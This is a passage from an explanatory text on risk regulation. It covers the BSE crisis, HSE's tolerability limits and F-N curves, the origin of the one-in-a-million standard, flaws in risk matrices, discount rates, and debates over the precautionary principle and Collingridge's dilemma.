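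Fry also reports Black's observation that regulators in Britain and Australia came to define risk as a threat to their own objectives. This definition works well for a regulator with one clear objective, but the British ministry that dealt with "mad cow disease" had at least two.

### "Remote"

In November 1986, British government vets identified a new disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which destroys the brain and always kills the animal. Within about a year, the epidemiologist John Wilesmith had traced it to meat and bone meal, a feed made from the remains of other animals. The government banned such feed for cattle and sheep in July 1988. For the cattle, officials soon had all three parts of a risk. The feed was the risk object, the herd was the object at risk, and Wilesmith had found the link between them.

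No one had shown that BSE could harm people. The government asked a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on the disease. In February 1989 the group reported that the risk to people appeared "remote". It reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which it thought had probably passed to cattle in their feed. People had lived with scrapie for some two centuries without any known harm. The group added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

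"Remote" sounds like a probability, but it has no number in it. Suppose that BSE would kill 100,000 people if it could infect them at all. A reader who took "remote" to mean one chance in a million would calculate

0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1 expected deaths

and a reader who took it to mean one in a hundred would calculate

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

Both are reasonable uses of the word. Nobody had any past cases from which to choose between them.

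Officials did act on the possibility of harm to people. From August 1988 they had sick cattle slaughtered and destroyed. The working party advised makers of baby food to leave out certain offal. In November 1989 the government banned the brain, spinal cord and some other organs of cattle from all human food, which probably prevented many infections.

The judgement did more damage by affecting how people carried out the rules. To anyone who believed the risk to people was remote, leaving a scrap of spinal cord on a carcass could seem a minor lapse. Slaughterhouse workers sometimes left pieces attached, and until December 1995 processors could strip meat from cattle backbones with machines that could pick up more of the cord. The feed ban had a similar weakness. Pig and poultry feed could still contain cattle remains, and many mills made it alongside cattle feed. Officials assumed that a cow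 would have to eat a lot of infected material to fall ill, but an experiment later showed that a gram could be enough. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed the disease.

The other consequence was that ministers tried to reassure the public about beef. In December 1988 a junior health minister, Edwina Currie, had said that most British egg production was infected with salmonella. Egg sales collapsed, and she resigned within two weeks. Ministers did not want the same to happen to beef. In May 1990, after vets found a similar brain disease in a pet cat, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. But the cat was a reason for more doubt. Nobody had known scrapie to infect cats, so BSE was perhaps not behaving like scrapie.

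Gummer's ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk* (von Scheve and Lange, 2023) describes situations in which people share a risk object but have different objects at risk. This was true of BSE, which made parents worry about their children and farmers about their income. The ministry had to answer to both groups, and a warning that protected the children could ruin the farmers.

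Not everyone who accepted the possible link stopped eating beef. In 1990 some schools took it off the menu, while many families went on buying it. *Risk, Danger, and Trust*, a paper that refines Boholm and Corvellec's theory, offers the explanation that people shut out a threatening thing only if they choose to distrust it.

### March 1996

Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) is a rare, fatal human brain disease that usually affects people in their sixties. By March 1996, a surveillance unit in Edinburgh had found ten cases with an unfamiliar pattern, all in people under 42. The government's advisory committee concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban, and the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, reported this to Parliament on 20 March.

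Within days the European Union had banned exports of British beef, and soon the British government barred meat from cattle over 30 months old from the food supply. Eating a hamburger was almost certainly less dangerous in 1996 than in 1988. But scientists could now point to a link between the cattle and the patients, which was the last element needed to define the risk.

Even then, nobody could say how many people would die. In 2000 a team led by the epidemiologist Azra Ghani estimated that there could eventually be anywhere from 63 to 136,000 cases. The disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

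The Phillips Inquiry, led by a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied about BSE, because ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote. It found most of their measures sensible, but some came late and some were badly enforced, partly because so many people thought human health was not really at stake. Over the years, officials had also come to cite the Southwood report as if it had settled the matter, leaving out its warning. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed in 1996. It also doubted that BSE had come from scrapie.

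### Would the procedures have done better?

An official applying Stirling's matrix in 1989 would have found that the probability of human infection was based on an analogy with sheep. That puts human infection under uncertainty, and some of the biology under ignorance, since nobody was sure what the infectious agent was. The government did make one response of the kind Stirling recommends for ignorance. In 1990 it set up the Edinburgh unit to watch for changes in CJD, which the unit later found.

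If the official had accepted that the risk from BSE was remote, Klinke and Renn's scheme would have classed it as a Medusa, because the probability and expected damage would be low but the public was alarmed. The recommended strategy for a Medusa is to build public trust. Klinke and Renn meant something better than having a minister pose with a hamburger, but the official would still have treated fear as the main problem, much as the government did.

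An official who doubted the analogy would have marked both the probability and the damage as uncertain, classified BSE as a Pythia risk and tightened the precautions. The German government's advisory council on global change did classify it that way in 1998, but people were already dying by then. The scheme's result therefore depends on the official's judgement. If that judgement is wrong, the official gets the wrong strategy and what seems like a good reason to follow it.

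Black and Baldwin's tasks address what went wrong more directly. Defining who was at risk would have exposed the ministry's divided duty, and linking the category to resources would have raised the question of who was checking the slaughterhouses. The IRGC's emphasis on open communication might have ensured that Southwood's conclusion was reported with his warning. But a ministry can formally complete every phase and still conclude that the risk is "remote".

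It is also easy to choose the right class for a hazard once the outcome is known. The published versions of these procedures all date from after March 1996, so their success in classifying BSE is only weak evidence that they work. Fry suggests that the scandal may even explain why European meat regulation became risk-based. A fairer test would include the worries of 1989 that came to nothing. A rule that requires precaution whenever the probability is unknown and the damage might be terrible would have covered BSE, but it would also have covered many harmless products, at a cost to their producers. We can't judge how good the rule is without counting those false alarms.

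Hindsight is less of a problem for the Phillips Inquiry's central criticism. The inquiry tried to judge people by what they knew at the time, and it thought that most of them deserved credit. But Southwood's warning was published in 1989, and a cat fell ill with a disease like BSE in 1990. Even without knowing that BSE would kill people, officials could have told slaughterhouse workers why the spinal cord had to be removed.

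## How is the line drawn between tolerable and intolerable risk?

In 1988, the year before Southwood's group called the risk from BSE "remote", Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) put figures on such terms. HSE, which regulates hazards from work, published the yearly chances of death from nuclear power stations that it would and would not tolerate. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the method to all the hazards HSE regulates.

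HSE uses "tolerable" to mean something less than "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get a benefit, such as electricity or a job, and expect somebody to keep it under control. A family may live near a chemical plant for years without ever finding the risk acceptable.

### Limits for one person

HSE's scheme has three regions. For risks of death, HSE gives figures for the boundaries between them.

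| Region | Yearly chance of death | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Change the activity or stop it, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million for anyone | Usually nothing further |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year is high. Over 40 years of work, it would kill about one worker in 25 (1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 4%). HSE sets a limit ten times stricter for members of the public, on whom somebody else imposes the risk. Luhmann calls a risk imposed by others a danger.

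HSE admits that these upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 people working in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates are far below the limit, which HSE derived from the activities hardest to control. They are also averages, which depend on who is included in the group. The construction rate, for example, covers both roofers and site clerks.

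Since few activities reach the upper limit, the duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" matters more in practice. An employer must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. British courts developed this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of a mine roadway collapsed. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, reduces the duty to two questions for the operator: what more can I do, and why have I not done it?

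An operator who answers "because it costs too much" has to show the sums. Suppose 100 workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a fire each year, and a sprinkler system would halve that for 20 years. The system would prevent

100 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.1 deaths

HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is £165,000. If the sprinklers cost less than that, the operator has to install them. If they cost £500,000, whether the operator has to install them depends on what "grossly" means. HSE assumes in its guidance that the cost may have to exceed the benefit by a larger factor as the risk gets closer to the upper limit. It mentions a suggested maximum factor of ten, but acknowledges that nobody has worked out how the factor should rise toward that maximum. Since £500,000 is about three times the benefit, the operator could refuse if the factor were two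 but not if it were four.

Inspectors can often avoid this calculation, because HSE expects employers to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there even when the machine runs for only five minutes.

Regulators don't always draw the line by numbers alone. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. Recorded deaths from adventure activities were rare, and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. The government nevertheless introduced licences for adventure centres after a public consultation supported them. HSE calls this kind of reaction a "societal concern" and formally considers it alongside the risk to each individual. This is realistic, but it means that a business can stay well within every published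 figure and still have its risk judged intolerable.

HSE gives figures only for deaths, and describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense. For most other harms, the line is a description of good practice. Thresholds for AI mostly work this way too, describing a use or an ability without giving a yearly probability. HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, not to tell companies what to do, but companies use it widely anyway. The title *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* suggests that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues think this has gone badly. HSE still listed the document in its *Expert guidance on risk management* in 2025.

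### One in a million

HSE justifies its lower boundary of one in a million a year by comparing it with other risks. A person's chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra one in a million is tiny. HSE also points out that people accept risks of about this size when they use gas and electricity or travel by air.

The same phrase has a different history among American environmental regulators. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, the toxicologist Kelly (1991) describes trying to find out why so many agencies treated a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer as the limit for hazardous waste sites. She and her colleagues telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Greenpeace and many others. Nobody could name the source of the figure, and one person had assumed that people just liked the sound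 of it.

Kelly traced the figure to a cranberry scare in 1959. Shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary advised people not to buy cranberries because some contained traces of a weedkiller that could cause cancer. The government then asked the National Cancer Institute how to determine what amounts of such chemicals were safe. Two of its scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, replied in 1961 with a method for designing animal tests. The method needed a definition of "safe", so for the sake of discussion they used a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer, a number Mantel later explained by saying, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

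In 1973, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed a risk level of 1 in 100 million for its proposed rules on residues of cancer-causing drugs in meat. The final version, in 1977, changed the level to 1 in a million. The FDA had asked the public to comment on the level and received only two comments on the proposal.

The FDA called this level "essentially zero". Regulators wouldn't spend time on a residue below it, and the FDA stated that it was not defining an acceptable level. Many of the other agencies that copied the number did use it as an acceptable level. Kelly compares this to setting a speed limit of one mile an hour because a test can't detect a car moving any slower.

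Kelly's stronger objection is that one in a million began as a level below which nobody needed to look at a risk and became a target that every waste site had to reach. Setting a very low threshold for ignoring risks costs little, but making every site meet it can cost billions of dollars. Her better-known objection, that the number's origin was arbitrary, is weaker, because somebody also chose the 1% flood, and that standard works tolerably well. In 1990 the EPA did put one in a million into its rules for waste sites, but only as a starting point, and it generally accepted risks of up to 1 in 10,000. Kelly also cites an analysis of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators in practice tolerated risks of around 1 in 10,000.

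The two uses of "one in a million" also cover different periods. HSE counts the chance of death in one year, and the American figure is the chance of getting cancer over a whole life. A yearly chance of one in a million, kept up for 70 years, is

70 × 0.000001 = 0.00007

or about 1 in 14,000. So a risk that HSE would call broadly acceptable could be 70 times too high for an American official who insisted on one in a million, even before allowing for the fact that not every cancer kills. The American estimates are usually upper bounds as well. The Open University warns its students that the true risk behind such a figure is probably lower and may be zero.

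Ochert (2000) reports in *It's a question of balance* that the US Congress once considered closing any factory that added a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The proposal appalled the risk analyst John Graham, who pointed out that a newborn baby has a four-in-a-million chance of being hit by a falling aeroplane. The comparison makes the factory's risk look small, but it doesn't show that people should accept it, because those who live nearby may benefit from aeroplanes but not from the factory, whose smoke they breathe.

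### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit for each individual can miss a disaster. Suppose 20,000 people live around a chemical plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance a year of dying because of it. Each of them is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. Together they can expect

20,000 × 0.000001 = 0.02 deaths a year

or one death every 50 years. But a toxic cloud doesn't kill people one at a time. If the only possible accident would kill 500 of them, the same figures mean a 1 in 25,000 chance each year of losing 500 people in an afternoon.

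Engineers describe this kind of risk with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales go up by factors of ten. The curve for a plant slopes downwards, since accidents that kill at least 500 people can't be more frequent than accidents that kill at least 50. A regulator can then draw a line on the same chart and check whether the plant's curve rises above it.

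HSE fixes one point on that line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. To get from a point to a line, somebody has to choose a slope. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites assumes a slope of −1, which means that when the number of deaths goes up tenfold, the tolerable frequency goes down tenfold. Frequency times deaths therefore stays the same all along the line:

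F × N = (1 ÷ 5,000) × 50 = 0.01

For 500 deaths, this gives

F = 0.01 ÷ 500 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000 a year. The imaginary plant, at 1 in 25,000, is over the line by a factor of two, although no single neighbour runs a risk that HSE would normally worry about.

The slope is an ethical choice. At −1, a single accident with 500 deaths counts the same as ten accidents with 50 deaths each. Many people think the single accident is worse, because it can destroy a whole community and overwhelm its hospitals. A regulator who agrees can choose a steeper line. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* notes that this favours designs that can't kill so many people at once. With a slope of −2, the limit for 500 deaths would be 1 in 500,000, ten times stricter than with a slope of −1. HSE's guidance mentions research that questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the mathematics. A resident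 looking at the chart would have to know what the slope meant to see that it was open to debate.

The anchor point comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where residents in the 1970s lived next to a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations. HSE studied the possible accidents, Parliament discussed its reports, and after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement, so the criterion, unlike the FDA's number, rests on a decision by elected politicians about a real case. But the plants already existed, and closing them would have been very expensive. Ministers might well have set a stricter limit for new plants on an undeveloped site.

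HSE sets a stricter limit for new houses near an existing chemical plant than for houses already there. It generally advises the planning authority to refuse new houses if the risk to a typical resident is above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the usual limit for the public. HSE explains that leaving houses unbuilt costs little compared with altering existing houses or plants. The limit therefore depends on the cost of meeting it, and a family in an existing house can legally live with a risk that would lead HSE to advise against building a new house next door.

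HSE has been cautious about enforcing the societal limit. In the 2000s, it estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. In guidance from that period, HSE called the region above the line "uncomfortably high" but told inspectors not to force operators to act on societal risk alone. Instead, it asked operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily and hoped for safer designs when old plants were replaced. That may have been sensible, given how uncertain the estimates were, but it made the limit more like a warning.

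### Coloured grids

Few organisations have the resources to estimate how often an accident at a plant would kill 500 people. Most sort their risks by colour, as the railway planners near Gothenburg did, and many get the colours from a *risk matrix*, a grid with probability on one axis, severity on the other, and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) lists uses from managing highway construction to assessing terrorism risk, and notes that hardly anyone had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

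Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, studied matrices mathematically. The simplest one measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and cuts each scale at 0.5:

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability above 0.5** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 scores 0.43 when the two are multiplied, but it falls in a medium cell because its probability is just under the cutoff. A risk with 0.55 for both scores only 0.30 but falls in the high cell. A manager who addresses high-rated risks first will therefore spend money on the smaller risk before the larger one.

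Scores in the high cell run from 0.25 to 1, and scores in a medium cell run from 0 to 0.5, so the two ranges overlap. Moving the cut wouldn't fix this, because the cells have horizontal and vertical boundaries, while risks of equal size lie along curves that slope down across the grid. No set of boxes can follow those curves exactly.

A risk matrix ranks risks even less accurately when the severe ones are also unlikely, as they often are. Suppose each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, and its size is the product of the two. A risk with a probability of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 has a size of 0.035 and is rated medium. A risk with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 has a size of 0.14, four times as large, but is rated low. Every low risk in this example is larger than every medium one. Cox called a matrix in this situation "worse than useless", since ranking the risks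 by coin toss would be more accurate.

Cox then asked which matrices would at least be consistent. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his three conditions. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. A risk that grows slightly must not jump from green to red without passing through a colour in between. And risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least where the colour is red or green. A two-by-two grid fails the second condition, because its low and high cells touch at the corner. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one arrangement passes:

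| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Green |

Even the one consistent matrix can rate a 30% chance of near-total disaster as green. If the scales are cut at one-third and two-thirds, a risk with a probability of 0.30 and a severity of 0.95 scores 0.29 and is green, while a risk with 0.40 for both scores only 0.16 but is yellow. Organisations don't often use this colouring. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the oil-industry papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

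People who run risk workshops tend to think this misses the point. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can mislead, especially in the hands of someone with an agenda. But he values them for getting people to talk, and thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. A grid on the wall also keeps a meeting on track and gets it finished. He compares studying a badly defined matrix by itself to testing a drug in a laboratory, where nobody takes it the way patients do. Glen Alleman, a reader who replied to *Eight to Late*, described a better-defined matrix. Engineers on the crewed spaceflight programme where he worked wrote a specific technical definition for each of the five levels on each scale, and did not multiply anything.

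*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, which found that a matrix was not always better than plain text. Labels helped when each step on a scale was a multiple of the one before. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version with cells that get bigger as the risk increases, which the British government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. The centre presents this version as a success, although people who used it answered 11 of 18 questions correctly and seven wrongly when asked which risk was worse.

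Talbot's defence covers the use of a matrix in a meeting, but not what often happens afterwards. In the oil industry, according to *JPT*, red means "unacceptable, mitigation required" and green means "acceptable". Once people use the colours to decide which risks get money, the boundaries between colours are thresholds, and it is fair to ask whether they put risks on the right side. People could use the matrix to start the discussion and then multiply likelihood by consequence for risks close to a boundary, but this requires figures, and they often use a matrix because they have none.

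### Who should decide?

Engineers can estimate how often a tank will explode, but they have no special authority to decide what frequency is tolerable. If a government lets them do both, it may find that nobody trusts the estimate or the limit.

This problem troubled American regulators in the early 1980s, when people disputed their decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Formaldehyde, which builders used in home insulation, gave rats nasal cancer. When the EPA declined in 1982 to treat it as a priority, critics accused officials of reinterpreting the science to suit a decision they had already made. Congress had asked for a study of how agencies assess such risks, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known to regulators as the Red Book.

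In a chapter of *Recommendations*, the committee told agencies to keep risk assessment clearly distinct from risk management. Assessment describes, as accurately as possible, what a substance might do to people's health. Management weighs those health effects against costs and other effects, which requires value judgements. The committee thought people could stop believing an assessment if they merely suspected that economic or political considerations had influenced it.

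The committee did not want to put the scientists in a separate agency. It found no clear evidence that agencies with separate staffs had kept politics out of their science any better. It also saw good reasons for scientists and officials to talk, since scientists need to know which policies are under consideration to estimate the effect of each, and officials need to understand how uncertain the estimates are. The committee preferred public written assessments, reviews by independent scientists, and uniform guidelines for the assumptions that assessors make when evidence is lacking.

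Those assumptions are where the distinction gets difficult. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to 10% of rats at a dose 1,000 times higher than people receive. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the risk to people is

0.10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If the body can deal with small doses safely, the risk may be zero. A study of a few hundred rats can't show which is true, so the assessor has to choose, and the choice can move the chemical from one side of a regulator's line to the other. An assessor who picks the first assumption because it is safer to overestimate has already made a judgement about policy.

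Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and law, emphasized this in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise American regulators. She argued that people negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and that the result matters because it determines who gets to decide. A panel of toxicologists chooses between the two assumptions if the choice counts as science, but Congress, a court, or people who live near the factory can also make the choice if it counts as policy.

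Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, found that scientists' judgment of a chemical's safety rested partly on an assumption about how farms work. Around 1980, British farmworkers wanted the government to ban 2,4,5-T, a weedkiller they blamed for illnesses and miscarriages. The government's scientific advisers concluded that it was safe if people used it as recommended. The farmworkers, who knew more about farms than the advisers did, replied that the protective clothing might be missing and that a worker whose boss wanted a field sprayed could hardly refuse because of the wind.

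These objections are right about how assessments work. HSE similarly admits that it is often very difficult to say where assessment stops and management begins. But the objections are less effective against the committee's proposal, because the committee had already said that an assessment can't be completely free of policy. It asked agencies to write their assumptions down. The farmworkers could challenge the words "as recommended" because the advisers had stated them. If the advisers had said only that the weedkiller was acceptable, nobody else could have told whether they had overlooked the missing gloves or had considered them and decided that the harvest mattered more.

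Separating the risk assessment from the decision about where to put the line also makes it harder to cheat. A minister who wants to keep a dangerous plant open can say that the jobs are worth a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster, and voters can disagree. The minister would find it much more comfortable to pressure the engineers into lowering the estimate to 1 in 50,000. The practical lesson from Jasanoff and Wynne is that people such as the farmworkers should see the assessment while somebody can still change it, rather than wait for the argument about where to put the line.

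Risk matrices do badly by this standard. The colour of each square is set in advance, so a planner who moves a risk from "likely" to "possible" changes both the estimate and the decision. If the planner moved it because the budget was short, the finished chart will show a yellow square but not the reason for it.

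## How is a timeframe for action set when no probability can be given?

A yearly chance of death is a suitable measure for a hazard that could occur at any time, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. Other harms will occur decades from now, if at all, but people have to pay now to prevent them. For these harms, a framework needs a rule for how much weight to give a distant harm and how long people may wait before acting on it.

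### What a distant harm is worth today

Economists deal with distance in time by *discounting*, which shrinks a future sum by a fixed rate for every year until it arrives:

present value = future loss ÷ (1 + rate)^years

Discounted at 3% a year, a loss of $1 billion in 50 years is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.03^50 today, or about $228 million. At 7% it is worth about $34 million. If a government could prevent the loss by spending $100 million now, doing so would be worth the money at 3% but not at 7%. Over a century the two values differ by a larger factor, with the loss worth about $52 million at 3% and little more than $1 million at 7%.

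The reasoning behind a rate appears in Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury. People prefer to have good things sooner. If later generations are richer, an extra pound will also mean less to them than it does to people now. The standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, adds these together:

rate = impatience + (growth in consumption × how fast extra money loses its value)

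The Treasury had been using 0.5% for impatience plus 1 times the 2% growth rate, which gives a discount rate of 2.5%. It then added one percentage point for catastrophes, since a disaster might wipe out a project's benefits before anyone enjoyed them. Freeman and Groom instead subtract half a point for rare disasters, because people impoverished by a disaster would value the benefits more. Both arguments are reasonable.

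With other changes, the review recommends a rate of 3% for most projects and 1.5% for what it calls social insurance, meaning projects such as pandemic preparedness that help most when society is doing worst. Both rates fall after 30 years. At these rates, a benefit of £1 billion in 50 years is worth about £251 million today in an ordinary project and £524 million in a social insurance project, so classifying a project as social insurance roughly doubles the present value of that benefit. The University of York (2026) reports that the government has since cut its main rate from 3.5% to 3% and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

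US discount rates have changed more abruptly. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, describes a default that went from 10% to 7%, then to a pair of rates, 3% and 7%. In November 2023, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office replaced the pair with 2%, at which the $1 billion loss is worth about $372 million. The next administration withdrew that guidance early in 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the executive order that reinstated the 2003 version. That April, the budget director also reinstated the 1992 circular from which the 7% comes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The official weight of the same distant loss rose and fell within a year and a half, without any new information about the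 loss.

Experts disagree about whether to publish a single discount rate. The law professor Cary Coglianese, a reviewer of the 2023 American draft, warned that a single rate would convey "a false sense of precision" (quoted in Blomquist 2024, *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4*). Freeman and Groom want one rate for any given risk and length of time, with no tests of alternatives. For projects that affect later generations, they would also publish the undiscounted benefits, so that people can argue about fairness separately. Their approach works well for comparing two roads, but for a harm in the 2080s the choice of rate may determine the result by itself, so Coglianese seems to have the better case.

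Cordes notes that doubt about the discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. If 3% and 7% are equally likely to be right, the average of the two present values for the $1 billion loss in 50 years is $131 million, equivalent to using a single rate of about 4.1%. For a loss in 100 years, the equivalent single rate is about 3.7%, because the present value at 7% is by then almost zero and the average depends almost entirely on the 3% rate. The British schedule already declined in this way, with HM Treasury applying 3.5% at first, 3.0% from year 31 and 2.5% after year 75. Since 2018 the Treasury has also excluded effects beyond 125 years, so a leak from a nuclear waste store in year 130 would add nothing to the total. Freeman and Groom want officials to analyse such effects separately.

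Officials still need a probability to get from a present value to an expected loss. If they have none, they can turn the calculation round and ask how likely the harm would have to be to justify the cost. If prevention costs $10 million, the break-even probability at 3% is

10 ÷ 228 ≈ 4.4%

and at 7% it is about 29%. People who can't agree on a figure may still agree that the chance is above 4%. If they can't agree even on that, they need some other basis for deciding when to act.

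### Before, during or after

A timeframe can be based on the stage that a threat has reached. In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson studied how liberal democracies respond to terrorism, climate change and epidemics. He found three "logics" for acting on a future that nobody can predict, which he distinguished mainly by when people intervene.

*Precaution* begins once somebody has identified a threat, even if the science is uncertain, and it has to take effect before the damage becomes irreversible. It restricts or halts an activity already under way, for instance with a moratorium on a new technology. Officials have to keep asking whether the restriction is in proportion to what the threat could become.

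*Pre-emption* begins earlier, before there is a definite threat to halt, so people try to change the conditions from which one might emerge. Anderson's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed an American strategy of acting against threats before they were fully formed. He also lists creating new viruses to control infectious disease. Both examples show why pre-emption is the most dangerous of the three, since a war can create new enemies and a virus can escape from a laboratory.

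Anderson argues that such side effects count as neither failures nor successes, because under the logic of pre-emption doing nothing is not an option and whatever follows is a fresh opportunity. This may describe how some officials thought, but it is a poor way to judge them. Inspectors never found the weapons stockpiles that the American and British governments had given as a reason for invading Iraq, and it seems fair to call that a failure.

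*Preparedness* means accepting that an event may happen and planning to limit its effects. After a 2004 law on civil emergencies, British authorities planned rest centres and evacuation points, and businesses set up back-up communications in anonymous industrial units. A rest centre is useful after a flood, a bomb or a power cut, so nobody has to estimate the probability of each. Preparedness is little use against a harm from which there is no recovery.

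Governments often combine these three approaches. Against bird flu, a government could close live poultry markets, pay a laboratory to breed the strain it fears, and add hospital beds. De Goede and Randalls (2009), in *Precaution, Preemption*, observe that people call for early action against terrorism and climate change in similar ways. Anderson would also ask whose lives the action protects. Carbon offsets, for example, are precautionary, but they let companies in rich countries keep emitting while paying for cuts in poorer ones.

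### Does precaution forbid everything?

Anderson notes that writers have counted more than 14 definitions of the precautionary principle. Under the weak ones, uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The UN climate convention has a clause of this kind. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't postpone measures just because the science is incomplete, though the measures should be cost-effective. This removes one argument for waiting, but it doesn't set a date or require any particular action.

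Strong versions of the precautionary principle require precautions. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak form, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that the strong form forbids every option, including the precautions. Nuclear power might cause an accident, so the principle forbids it. Closing the reactors means burning more coal for a time, and coal smoke kills people, so the principle forbids that too. Germany began closing its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and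 Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. For example, a reactor accident is easy to picture, but nobody can identify which particular deaths coal smoke caused.

One reply, from the philosopher Daniel Steel, is that if a possible harm is serious enough to justify a ban, a harm of the same kind that the ban might cause must count equally. The precautionary principle then compares dangers, and it forbids everything only if every option is equally bad. This removes the contradiction, but it brings the principle much closer to the balancing of costs and benefits that its supporters had hoped to avoid.

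Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, narrowed the principle instead. He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The feared outcome must also be realistic. Suppose a country is deciding on a new pesticide that would slightly improve harvests but might wipe out its bees, and nobody can say how likely that is. If food is plentiful, the worst result of refusing is slightly more expensive bread, so under Gardiner's rule the country should refuse. The rule no longer applies if people are going hungry, because refusing then has an unacceptable outcome too.

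Sunstein accepted a principle against catastrophe for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, so he and Gardiner disagree less than their dispute suggests. Another, weaker reply is that the strong form of the precautionary principle only decides who has to produce the evidence. A drug company does know more about its drug than the public does, but patients may die while it collects that evidence.

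### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought there was rarely a good time to apply even a good rule about precaution. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

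For example, American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. Over the following decades, refineries and car makers designed their products around it. By the time governments decided in the 1970s that the lead was poisoning children, drivers owned millions of cars built for leaded petrol. The United States didn't end its sale for ordinary road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

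Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This means noticing errors early and not letting too much depend on one design. Stirling gives similar advice about ignorance.

The dilemma is only a tendency. Some doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, so people weren't completely ignorant of the danger at the early stage. The world phased out chlorofluorocarbons within a few decades of agreeing to, partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes. How hard late control is depends a good deal on whether substitutes are available.

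### Fixing the date in advance

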